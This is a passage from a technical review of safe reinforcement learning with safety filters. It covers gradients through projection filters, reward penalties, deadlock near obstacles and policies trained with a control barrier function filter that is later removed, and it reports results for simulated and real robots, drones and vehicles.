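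Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the correct update combines the probability of the proposed action with the value of the executed one. The executed action has no ordinary probability density because the filter maps many proposed actions to a single point. Treating the filter as part of the environment gives this combination automatically, without changing the learning algorithm.

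An off-policy algorithm can store the executed action, because it can learn from actions its own policy didn't choose. The buffer then records how the car responds to each action. But at 14 m and 10 m/s it contains no action above −3, so the critic's value for +2 is extrapolated. If that value is too high, the policy keeps proposing +2, the filter keeps replacing it with −3, and the buffer never gets the data that would correct the error.

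Gros and colleagues find a related problem in Q-learning, a family of methods that has no separate actor and picks the action with the best estimated value. Filtering that action does not generally give the best permitted action. For example, with no obstacles, a robot might do best to drive straight ahead at 2 m/s. Near an obstacle, the filter slows it to 0.5 m/s in the same direction, although sidestepping might be much better. Gros and colleagues recommend searching only the permitted actions for the one with the best value, which also avoids actions for which the critic's estimates are only guesses.

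### The gradient through the filter

In the third treatment, the filter is the last layer of the policy network. The critic estimates the value of the executed action, and the algorithm backpropagates through the filter to compute how the proposed action should change.

For one barrier condition a·u ≥ b, an active filter executes

u = u_prop + (b − a·u_prop)a/‖a‖².

If the proposal changes by a small vector δ, the second term changes by −a(a·δ)/‖a‖². The executed action therefore changes by

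(I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A change along the constraint's edge passes through unaltered. A change in the direction of a, at right angles to the edge, disappears, because (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²)a = a − a = 0.

For the robot near the obstacle, the filter cuts an approach speed of 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The critic's gradient may indicate that a slower approach and a faster sidestep would both increase the reward, but only the gradient's sideways component reaches the policy.

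The car has only one action, so its matrix is the single number 1 − a²/a² = 0. Suppose the best action at 14 m is to brake at 4 m/s² and the policy proposes +2. The critic's slope at −3 correctly points toward harder braking, but the filter's derivative multiplies that slope by zero, so the policy gets no gradient from this state. It may still improve there if updates from other states change the network in the right direction.

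A random policy loses less of the gradient because, with the normal distribution above, about 24% of proposed actions pass through the filter unchanged and still carry a gradient. Slack in the constraint also lets a little of the gradient through, but with a penalty weight of 1,000 on the slack, the derivative for the car is 1/(1 + 1,000a²) = 1/4,001, which is too small to help.

Gros and colleagues derive the general matrix for several constraints and for curved ones. With flat constraints, it keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along every active edge. If there are as many independent active constraints as action components, the gradient is zero. They advise designers to include the matrix because leaving it out generally biases the gradient. This advice is mathematically sound, since a slightly different proposal would make no difference to the car. But when the unbiased gradient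 is zero, the policy can't learn from it that a much lower proposal would be better.

Treating the filter as part of the environment loses the same information in the critic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call the common cause action aliasing: many proposals lead to the same executed action, so they all have the same value. For the car, a perfect critic would assign the same value to every proposal above −3, which would give the policy no direction for improvement there. A real critic is a network fitted to limited data, and its inaccuracy can help, because it may smooth the corner at −3 and leave a useful slope above it. When the algorithm differentiates through the filter, that direction is always missing, however inaccurate the critic is.

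Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both effects in one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic for that state and then improved a single action over 50 updates. Without a filter, the updates reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter in the environment, the action settled outside the permitted set, at a point that the filter would not have mapped to the best action. With the filter in the policy, the action did not move perpendicular to the edge of the permitted set.

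### A penalty in the missing direction

The fourth treatment subtracts w‖u_prop − u‖² from the reward, where the designer chooses the weight w. For one barrier condition, the squared correction is (b − a·u_prop)²/‖a‖², and its negative gradient with respect to u_prop is twice the correction. The penalty therefore pushes the proposal in the direction that the filter's derivative removes.

At 14 m, a proposal of +2 m/s² receives a penalty of 25w because the filter changes it by 5 m/s². A proposal of +1 m/s² receives a penalty of 16w, so the critic's value now varies with the proposal and the policy learns to propose less acceleration. The critic also adds up future penalties, so if braking at 4 m/s² now avoids corrections over the next second, the policy can learn to brake harder than the filter requires.

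In principle, the penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best, because an agent can always propose the action that the filter would have executed, collect the same reward and incur no penalty. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) use a similar argument to expect that a filtered and penalised agent will converge to an optimal policy that needs no corrections. They add that the weight affects the result in practice. A policy that explores at random cannot propose exactly the limit at every step. If its mean is at the limit of −3 and its standard deviation is 2, half its proposals lie above the limit and the average penalty is 2w per step. A large w can therefore make the agent stay well below the limit even if the best action is at the limit.

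A reward penalty does not help a policy that learns through the filter's derivative, because that derivative is still zero in the same direction. Two alternatives bypass the derivative. One adds the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This moves a proposal of +2 towards −3, but the push disappears at −3, the edge of the permitted set, so the policy never moves further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose the other, which trains a second critic to predict a proposal's total present and future penalties. The critic's gradient reaches the policy without passing through the filter, and it can push the policy towards actions well inside the set.

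### Environment or policy?

Markgraf and colleagues prove that putting the filter in the environment and putting it in the policy give the same best achievable value. For on-policy algorithms with a state-value critic, the two approaches are also the same at every update if the networks start out identical. The critic doesn't take an action as input, so it doesn't matter whether the designer treats the proposed action or the corrected one as the agent's. The proof covers algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), but not soft actor-critic or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy method, because those two modify the basic gradient.

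The choice matters for deterministic policies, which output one action per state and rely on the slope of an action-value critic. Markgraf and colleagues tested one such algorithm, twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), on four simulated tasks:

- A pendulum with one action had to stay upright.
- A planar quadrotor with two thrusts had to hover at a point.
- A robot had to reach a goal by a short path around three obstacles.
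- A building controller had to run a battery and a heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms at the right temperature.

Each version was trained seven times. The table gives the mean return, where higher (less negative) is better. For the versions with a penalty or extra loss, it gives the result for the best of four weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | Environment, reward penalty | Filter in policy | Policy, direct loss | Policy, penalty critic |
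|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without extra terms, differentiating through the filter was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs did not converge. It did well on the pendulum, where the filter intervened only about four times per episode, compared with about 200 times, or almost every step, on the quadrotor. Frequent intervention could be a result of poor training as well as a cause, since a policy that receives no gradient cannot learn to stop triggering the filter.

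Both extra terms improved the version with the filter in the policy on every task. The direct loss worked best on the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the permitted set. The penalty critic worked best on the other three tasks, where safety and reward mostly favour the same actions. These comparisons somewhat favour the modified versions, because the weight for each was chosen from four options, while the plain versions had no such weight to tune. Returns also varied widely between runs, so I would not read much into the small differences.

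The reward penalty was the hardest to tune. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and raised the return. On the pendulum, the same weight eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C, a weight of 0.5 raised the pendulum's return from −177 to −25. On the obstacle task, every weight made A2C worse, and a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19 to −50 and increased interventions.

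None of the filters in these experiments was a CBF filter. For the pendulum and the quadrotor, the filter calculated every state that the system might reach at the next step and required all of them to lie in a robust control-invariant set, one that some controller can keep the system inside despite disturbances. For the building, it required the reachable states to stay within fixed limits on battery charge and temperature. For the obstacle task, it calculated a set of collision-free actions at each step. The analysis still applies to a CBF filter, because it requires only that the filter pick the nearest action in a convex set, and barrier conditions define such a set. The computing times do not carry over to a CBF filter. Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, mainly because a general-purpose solver had to differentiate a complicated optimisation problem, whereas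 the derivative for a single barrier condition is the short formula above.

### A robust CBF filter inside the policy

Emam and colleagues had already put a CBF filter inside the policy. Their filter protects against an unknown disturbance in the dynamics. A GP for each state variable gives a range for the disturbance, and these ranges form a box. The filter finds the corner of the box that lowers dh/dt most and requires the barrier condition to hold there. The condition is linear in the action whatever the shape of h, so this filter, unlike RL-CBF's, can handle round obstacles.

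The agent learns with soft actor-critic. The replay buffer stores the executed actions, and the critic learns their values. To update the policy, the algorithm draws a new proposal in a stored state and solves the QP again. It then computes the derivative of the critic's value for the filtered action with respect to the proposal, using the equations that the QP's solution must satisfy. These extra computations slow training, but the trained policy still needs only one QP per step.

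In a second version, the agent also practises in its learned model. It starts from stored states, simulates a few steps with the safety filter applied, and adds the results to its training data. The simulated runs are short because model errors accumulate. The designer must know the reward function and the safety constraints in advance, so this version does not suit a robot that discovers obstacles only as it encounters them.

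Emam and colleagues compared both versions with two alternatives that treated the filter as part of the environment. One was plain soft actor-critic, and the other added RL-CBF's network for predicting past corrections. They trained each method with ten random seeds, and no run violated a constraint.

In the first task, a unicycle robot, which moves forwards and turns, had to reach a goal among circular obstacles on a simulated slope. All four methods learned a good policy. Practising in the model sped up learning most, while differentiating through the filter on its own helped only slightly. Emam and colleagues attribute this small gain to the round obstacles, because the filter's output changes smoothly enough around them for an ordinary critic to learn.

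The second task adapted Cheng and colleagues' line of five cars. The agent had to use as little acceleration as possible while keeping its car at least 3.5 m from the neighbouring ones. The other cars responded 10% more strongly to their commands than the model predicted. Both versions with the filter in the policy learned much faster than the alternatives, and plain soft actor-critic failed to learn a useful policy in several of its ten runs. The filter can make the car brake or accelerate abruptly, and a critic trained only on proposed actions has to learn these jumps as if they were part of the environment's behaviour.

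This result seems to conflict with Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, but the controlled car's action is one-dimensional, so the filter's derivative is practically zero whenever the filter is active and can hardly explain the improvement. The improvement more likely came from training the critic on executed actions and filtering every new proposal before the critic evaluated it. Both can be done without differentiating the QP, but Emam and colleagues did not test that version, so their experiment does not separate the effect of these two steps from that of the derivative. Their policy was also stochastic, so some of its proposals in each state could pass through the filter unchanged and carry a gradient, whereas TD3 proposes only one action per state.

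### A critic that ignores future corrections

A critic that accounts for the filter learns where the filter intervenes. This is useful if the obstacles don't move. If they do, the critic still assigns low values to places where obstacles used to be, so the policy avoids those places unnecessarily.

Emam and colleagues' remedy changes one term in the critic's target. The usual target for the value of an executed action is

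reward + γ q(next state, next proposal + next correction).

Their modular critic leaves out the next correction:

reward + γ q(next state, next proposal).

The correction to the current action has to stay, because it helped produce the reward and the next state. The policy then learns from the critic's values for unfiltered proposals, as if there were no obstacles. The filter still corrects every action the robot takes, so the change does not affect safety.

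These are the same updates that ordinary soft actor-critic makes when its buffer holds executed actions. Near an obstacle, the critic has no data about driving straight ahead, so it has to extrapolate from places where the robot could do so. This extrapolation can mislead a policy in its training environment, but it also makes the critic transferable. Extrapolating should work when the task is similar everywhere, as when driving to a goal on open ground. It would work less well if the ground near obstacles differed in ways that affect the reward.

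Emam and colleagues tested the trained policies in 200 new obstacle layouts without further learning. The tests used the unicycle and a planar quadcopter. During training, the quadcopter also had to stay near a safety pilot. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

| Training method | Unicycle | Planar quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Filter as part of the environment | 21% | 34% |
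| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
| Differentiable filter with modular critic | 63% | 69% |

The modular critic raised completion from 17% to 63% on the unicycle and from 52% to 69% on the quadcopter. The unicycle's gain of 46 percentage points over 200 layouts is far too large to be due to a lucky choice of layouts, although Emam and colleagues do not report how completion varied between training runs. The policy that trained without obstacles did even better. A designer with a simulator or an empty hall could train that way and add the filter afterwards, so the modular critic is most useful when the training site has hazards that nobody can remove.

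A policy that ignores obstacles and heads straight for its goal relies on the filter to get around them. This is a drawback because the filter only selects the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed and does not plan a detour.

### Penalties and safe starts on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied an on-policy learner, PPO, on a small quadrotor. During training, they filtered its actions, stored the actions it proposed, and subtracted the squared correction from the reward. They also started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, inside limits 5% smaller than the figure. The best possible return was 250. They trained each method five times and tested each policy from 100 starting states, with and without the filter.

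| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
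| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Jerkiness measures how much the motor commands changed over a flight. The few violations with the filter came from slack in its constraints.

The penalty most clearly affects how much the policy depends on the filter. With w = 0.1 or 1, the policy flew well with the filter but very poorly without it, because it had learned to propose bad actions and let the filter correct them. With w = 10, the return was the same with or without the filter, but the unfiltered drone still broke its limits, so the penalty can't replace the filter. The differences in return among the better methods are small compared with their standard deviations of about 14, so w = 10 looks like a better choice than w = 1, which had the highest return. It gave much smoother flight for about 3 points less return.

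With filtering, penalties and safe starts combined, the agent also passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps as with unfiltered, unpenalised training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so the reduction is useful when training requires expensive real flights, but not when it can use a fast simulator. In a more detailed simulator, where the physics took most of the computing time, the filter slowed training by only about 14%.

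The researchers then trained policies in that detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real drone with the filter on. The best possible return was 375. Policies scored an average of 264 after training without a filter or penalty, 312 after training with a penalty for violations, and 316 after training with the filter and w = 1. Training with the penalty and no filter therefore achieved most of the improvement. None of the policies learned on the real drone, so the flights do not test exploration on hardware.

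The drone used a predictive filter, which at every step computed a sequence of future actions, 20 steps long in the main simulation, that ended in a known safe set. The three changes to training depend little on how the filter works, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that they apply equally to CBF filters, which can run much faster. The penalty needs only the proposed and executed actions. For safe starts, a CBF filter can check that h ≥ 0. The car may start 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, where h = 20 m, but not 30 m from it at the same speed, where h = −10 m. This check is only as reliable as h, whereas the predictive filter has to find an actual plan from each starting state.

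The best weight w for one filter is unlikely to be the best for another, because it depends on how early the filter intervenes. At 14 m and 10 m/s, a CBF filter with α = 0.5 changes a proposal of +2 to −4, for a penalty of 36w. With α = 2 the penalty is 9w, and with α = 5 it is zero. Lowering α to make the filter more cautious therefore also increases the penalty, so the designer may need to reduce w to keep the agent from braking far too early.

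## What filtering does to final performance

An agent can adapt to its filter, but it can never execute an action that the filter forbids. Many researchers therefore expect filtering to worsen the agent's final policy. Oh and colleagues cite several papers whose authors share this concern, including Gros and colleagues' work on projection. They also cite studies in which a controller that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the machine switched rapidly between the controller's commands and the filter's.

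A filtered agent's final performance should be compared with that of the best policy that never fails. An unfiltered agent can earn more reward simply because it is allowed to crash. For example, if the reward depends only on how soon a car reaches a wall, the best unfiltered policy drives into the wall at full speed.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues define this benchmark as a safety-critical Markov decision process, which adds a set of failure states to an ordinary one. The agent maximizes expected discounted reward among policies that have zero probability of ever failing. Let Ω* be the largest control-invariant set. An action is safe in a state if every possible next state lies in Ω*.

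A perfect filter φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a). It has two properties at every state in Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The filtered decision process is the same task with the filter treated as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω*, the agent may propose any action, and the reward and next state depend on φ(s, a).

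Oh and colleagues' theorem has three parts. First, it guarantees safety, because the filtered system never leaves Ω*. Second, if a learning algorithm converges on every decision process with bounded rewards and rules that stay fixed over time, it also converges on the filtered process, which is another process of the same kind. Third, if a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the value of the best safe policy in the original process.

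The proof of the third part compares two equations for the best achievable value V. In the original process, the agent chooses among safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}

In the filtered process, it chooses among all actions, but the filter decides what happens:

V(s) = max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]}

Here s′ is the next state after the executed action. As a runs through all actions in the second equation, φ(s, a) is always safe by the filter's first property and takes every safe action as a value by its second. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same actions, so the two equations are equivalent. Since γ is less than 1, they have only one bounded solution, and the best values are equal.

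For example, suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s², brake at 3 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², and only the two braking actions are safe, with long-run values of 4 and 6 respectively. The filter replaces acceleration with braking at 3 m/s², so proposing acceleration also has a value of 6. The best value in the filtered process therefore equals the best safe value, and an agent that proposes acceleration loses nothing as long as the filter stays in place.

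The theorem describes where learning ends if it converges, but not how long that takes. Convergence proofs exist for simple methods such as tabular Q-learning, but they require the agent to keep exploring enough. Neural-network learners often lack such proofs, and the loss of gradient behind a filter can still stop them short of the optimum. If the final policy is poor, the theorem rules out the explanation that a perfect filter made a better safe policy impossible.

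### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-wheel-drive car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the wall. Each observation contained 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute reachability on a grid.

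The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter switches to the fallback policy when the network's estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car almost comes to a stop without a failure. This check is valid even if the fallback policy is poor, because a stationary car stays safe in these tasks.

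The task policies were trained with soft actor-critic. One baseline was the same algorithm without a filter, and its episodes ended at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected total cost. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps per run in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors, but it had fewer than either baseline. In Goal, both filtered agents matched the return of unfiltered soft actor-critic, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning there by preventing wasted attempts in which an untrained car drives fast and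 hits the wall.

These results are good evidence that a filter need not harm learning, but the tasks are a weak test of a restrictive filter. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars, so the best policy may rarely need an action near the edge of the safe set. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback policy. Without a simulator, that training would have to run on the real machine and would need its own safeguards.

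### How far the theorem covers barrier functions

None of these experiments used a CBF filter, and a CBF filter with a finite α is not perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense because it can alter safe actions, which breaks the second property. At 14 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the filter replaces a proposal to coast with braking at 3 m/s², although the car could coast for another 0.4 s and still stop in time.

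Although Oh and colleagues do not state this result, the proof still suggests that the optimum for an agent with a CBF filter is the best policy the filter permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy. A CBF filter leaves every action that satisfies the barrier condition unchanged and maps every other action to one that does, so the proof still holds if "safe" in the two equations is replaced with "permitted by the barrier condition".

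The size of the loss depends on α and the task. Suppose the car starts 60 m from the wall at its top speed of 20 m/s and has to get close to the wall as soon as possible. With a perfect filter, it can coast for one second and then brake fully. The table gives the shortest possible times, calculated by letting the car follow the barrier condition's limit exactly.

| Filter | Time to come within 1 m | Time to come within 10 cm |
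|---|---|---|
| CBF, α = 0.5 | 6.0 s | 10.6 s |
| CBF, α = 1 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s |
| CBF, α = 2 | 4.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Perfect | 4.4 s | 4.8 s |

With α = 2 the loss is negligible, but with α = 0.5 the car takes more than twice as long to come within 10 cm of the wall. It slows down near the wall because h can shrink no faster than e^(−αt). More training cannot shorten these times. If the task were to stop 10 m from the wall, even a cautious filter would delay the car less. Filtering would not reduce final performance at all on a task whose best policy always satisfies the barrier condition.

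A discrete-time CBF requires the next value of h to be at least ρ times the present one. With ρ = 0, it permits every action that keeps the next state in the safe set, so it is a perfect filter if that set is the largest control-invariant one and the model is exact. However, the designer gives up the early, gentle intervention that makes CBFs attractive, and the filter then intervenes only at the edge of the set, where any model error can let the state leave it.

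The theorem also assumes that the filter never changes. A filter that narrows its error band with new data, or enlarges its safe set between episodes, changes the agent's environment with each update, so the convergence result does not apply while the updates continue. If they eventually stop, the result should apply from then on, and the final filter will determine how good the best policy can be. This too is an inference from the assumptions. A critic trained under earlier filters may also take a while to adjust to the final one.

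In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem and add that it guarantees nothing about their own robot, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one. Still, their simulated humanoid, which had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and 97% of the return it earned without a filter. They also tested a system with the car's basic dynamics, where their filter earned the highest return of all the methods that had no avoidable violations. The comparison included a CBF filter, but it was designed for a model that treated velocity as the action, so the result is weak evidence about a CBF built for the true dynamics.

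Competition needs a separate theorem because a robot's best policy depends on its opponent's. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Turning Safety into Competence* that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. They approximated such filters with a learned relative of the CBF that scores state-action pairs, and trained simulated four-legged robots to race past each other to a touchdown line. Their robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. However, the rules rewarded safety, because a robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost immediately.

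### Deadlock

A filtered system can also stop at a safe point short of its goal and stay there. Suppose a robot's action is its velocity, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred 3 m to the right of the robot's target. The policy always steers straight towards the target. If the robot reaches the far side of the obstacle, 4 m from the target, the policy's action points straight at the obstacle. The filter removes all motion towards the obstacle, and since the action has no sideways component, the filtered velocity is zero. The robot stays at the obstacle's edge, where h = 0, without violating the safety guarantee.

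Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the exact condition for such a point, which they call an undesired equilibrium. They assume that the policy would reach the target from everywhere if there were no filter. Let k(x) be the policy's action and G the matrix of weights on the action components in the QP. The filtered system has an undesired equilibrium at x exactly when h(x) = 0 and, for some negative number δ,

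f(x) + g(x)k(x) = δ g(x)G⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇h(x).

For the robot, with equal weights, this means the policy points directly against the gradient of h, straight at the obstacle. The equilibrium must have h = 0 because an active filter makes dh/dt equal −αh, and dh/dt is zero when the system is stationary. Changing α, or choosing a different h for the same safe set, therefore doesn't move the equilibrium.

Whether the robot actually gets stuck depends on what happens nearby. Let the policy's velocity be (−k₁x, −k₂y), where x is the distance along the line through the target and the obstacle's centre, and y is the distance to the side. At an angle θ around the obstacle from its far side, the part of this velocity that runs along the edge is

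sin θ · [3k₁ + (k₁ − k₂)cos θ].

If the expression is positive for small positive θ, the robot slides away from the far point. When both gains are 1, the expression is 3 sin θ, so even the slightest sideways displacement grows and the robot slides round the obstacle. When k₂ is 5, the expression becomes sin θ(3 − 4 cos θ), which is negative for angles up to about 41°. A robot that touches the obstacle within that range slides back to the far point and stays there. Most robots coming from that side will get stuck this way, because the large k₂ first lines them up with the target and then drives them into the obstacle.

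*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that such traps can appear even with a linear system and one convex obstacle. It studies a quadratic program that combines a barrier condition with a condition that drives the system to its target, and proposes an extension that avoids these equilibria on the edge of the safe set. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria of such programs and proposes another modification.

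*Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) analyzes filters without the extra condition, for linear systems with two state variables and an elliptical obstacle. If the system has only one action, the filter always creates exactly one undesired equilibrium, a saddle point that traps only the starting states on a single curve. If the system has two actions, as the robot does, the policy determines whether a stable trap appears.

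Mestres and colleagues show that, besides deadlocking, a filtered system can circle forever or drift away without limit, even though the unfiltered policy would have reached its target. They give conditions on the filter's parameters that prevent unbounded motion, and further conditions that rule out endless cycles in systems with two state variables. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives related conditions for linear systems with any number of state variables and flat-sided constraints, including conditions under which every path reaches the target.

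None of this contradicts Oh and colleagues' theorem, because the trapped robot follows a fixed policy, and a better policy for the filtered process would steer around the obstacle. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to do this if being stuck earns less reward than arriving, as Cohen and Belta's learning policy did when a fixed controller got stuck. Random exploration should also move a robot off a saddle point quickly. It may not free the robot from a stable trap, because the robot slides back after every small sideways step, so the agent may rarely discover what lies beyond the obstacle.

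### Tuning the policy and filter together

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune a linear policy and its filter together by adjusting the policy's gains, the rate α and the weights in the QP. In each round, they simulate the filtered system from a sample of starting states and compute a loss equal to the squared distance from the target at the end of the run plus a smaller term for the distance along the way. A run that ends in a trap has a high loss, so gradient descent moves the parameters away from values that create traps. For the robot above, lowering k₂ from 5 to below 4 would remove the stable equilibrium.

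The update rule also constrains every step to keep the unfiltered policy stable, so that it would reach the target if there were no obstacles. The designer can therefore stop the optimisation at any time and still have a stable policy.

The tests simulated a robot moving in a plane, with its velocity as the action and 512 starting states per round. In a disc-shaped safe set, the initial filter created two undesired equilibria, one of them stable. After training, none was visible and every simulated path reached the target. With one circular obstacle, the stable equilibrium disappeared after training, but an unstable one appeared to remain. With five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the initial system had three stable undesired equilibria. After training, all the remaining equilibria were unstable, and every sampled path reached the target.

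An unstable equilibrium remains around an obstacle under any controller that varies smoothly. Some starting states lead the robot round the left side and others round the right, and on the boundary between them the robot goes neither way. A single unstable equilibrium is therefore the best possible outcome for one obstacle.

The method applies only to linear systems with linear policies, and it needs a model to differentiate through the simulated runs. It guarantees that the unfiltered policy is stable, but it does not guarantee that traps are removed, and the only evidence that it removes them is three simulated examples. A neural-network policy on a nonlinear machine could have traps that nobody has located, so a designer should test for runs that stop early as well as for violations.

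### Adding a filter after training

Zhang and colleagues explain why training a policy without a filter and adding one only for deployment can lower the return. The filter makes the smallest change needed to keep the current action safe. That change may leave the agent in a poor position later, and a fixed policy cannot adapt to it.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two safety filters on a robot whose policy was learned from human demonstrations. One is a CBF filter, and the other slows the robot along its intended path when a person is nearby. In tests on the real robot, the success rate was 43% with the CBF filter and 80% with the slowing filter. The CBF filter often pushed the robot sideways into situations that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy could not recover from them.

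Adding a filter can also raise performance when the unfiltered policy performs badly because it crashes. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports tests with ten unsafe driving policies on simulated roads. Filters based on backup manoeuvres eliminated collisions, including on roads the policies had not been trained on. They also raised traffic flow from 0.87 to between 1.18 and 1.21 vehicles per second, because more vehicles reached their exits. Other CBF filters in the same tests did not prevent every collision.

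### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter that keeps running after training needs a state estimate and computing time at every step. Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to avoid this for humanoid robots, whose sensors are noisy and whose onboard computing time is limited. The agent trains in simulation with a CBF filter, and an extra reward trains the policy to propose actions that the filter doesn't need to correct. The robot then runs the policy without the filter.

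With the barrier condition written as a·u ≥ b, the extra reward is

min(a·u_prop − b, 0) + exp(−‖u_prop − u‖²/σ²) − 1,

where u is the executed action and σ is a constant. The first term is zero if the proposal satisfies the barrier condition and otherwise equals minus the shortfall. The remaining terms add a penalty that grows with the correction but never exceeds 1, so a very bad proposal does not swamp the learning signal through this part.

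If a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle, α = 1 limits its approach speed to 0.5 m/s. A proposal to approach at 2 m/s has a shortfall of 1.5 and a second penalty of almost exactly 1, so its reward is −2.5. A proposal of 0.6 m/s receives only about −0.14 with σ = 0.5, the value Yang and colleagues used in their navigation task. In that task they multiplied this reward by 100, while the reward for progress towards the goal was at most 20 per step. Training therefore strongly favoured a policy that satisfied the barrier condition without correction by the filter.

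In that task, a robot moving in two dimensions had to reach a goal among obstacles, with the start, goal and obstacles placed at random. Yang and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and tested each in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of tests in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
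| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone performed very well with the filter in place, but when the filter was removed, it performed worse than a policy that had never had one. Like the drone policies that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with small penalties, it had learned to rely on the filter to correct its actions.

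The barrier reward fixes most of this problem, and training with it alone works almost as well as training with both the reward and the filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is well within the chance variation of 1,000 tests. In this task, the filter helped mainly during training, when the two filtered agents avoided violations and converged faster. It may also have made the policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues tested the policies without a filter and added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward alone. That gap is too large to result from the choice of test layouts, but the paper gives only one success rate for each method, so the gap could partly reflect one lucky training run.

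Removing the filter raises even the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That rate may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a padded box, but hardly for a vehicle.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in a detailed simulation of its body. Each policy set the target positions of 12 leg and hip joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, h was the clearance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, which the filter treated as a cylinder. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so that the robot would not catch its toe. Both functions used simplified models of the robot's motion.

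The policies trained in simulation and ran on the real robot with no further training and no filter. The robot steered around obstacles that it located with a camera, even when its velocity command pointed into them. It had no camera view of the stairs, so it relied on sensors in its joints and body to climb wooden steps 14 cm high. It also climbed concrete steps outdoors. The robot climbed indoor steps 30 cm high with the CBF-RL policy, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the filter and barrier reward.

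These tests show that the trained behaviour can carry over to hardware. Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts succeeded, so the failure rate is unknown. The tests also don't separate the effects of the filter and the barrier reward, because the comparison policy had neither.

No formal guarantee remains once the filter is removed. Yang and colleagues' bound on discretisation error applies to executed actions that satisfy the barrier condition, and without the filter nothing forces the network to output such actions. The barrier reward only makes violations less likely in situations that resemble those seen in training. Even Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' best-tuned drone policy broke its limits without the filter.

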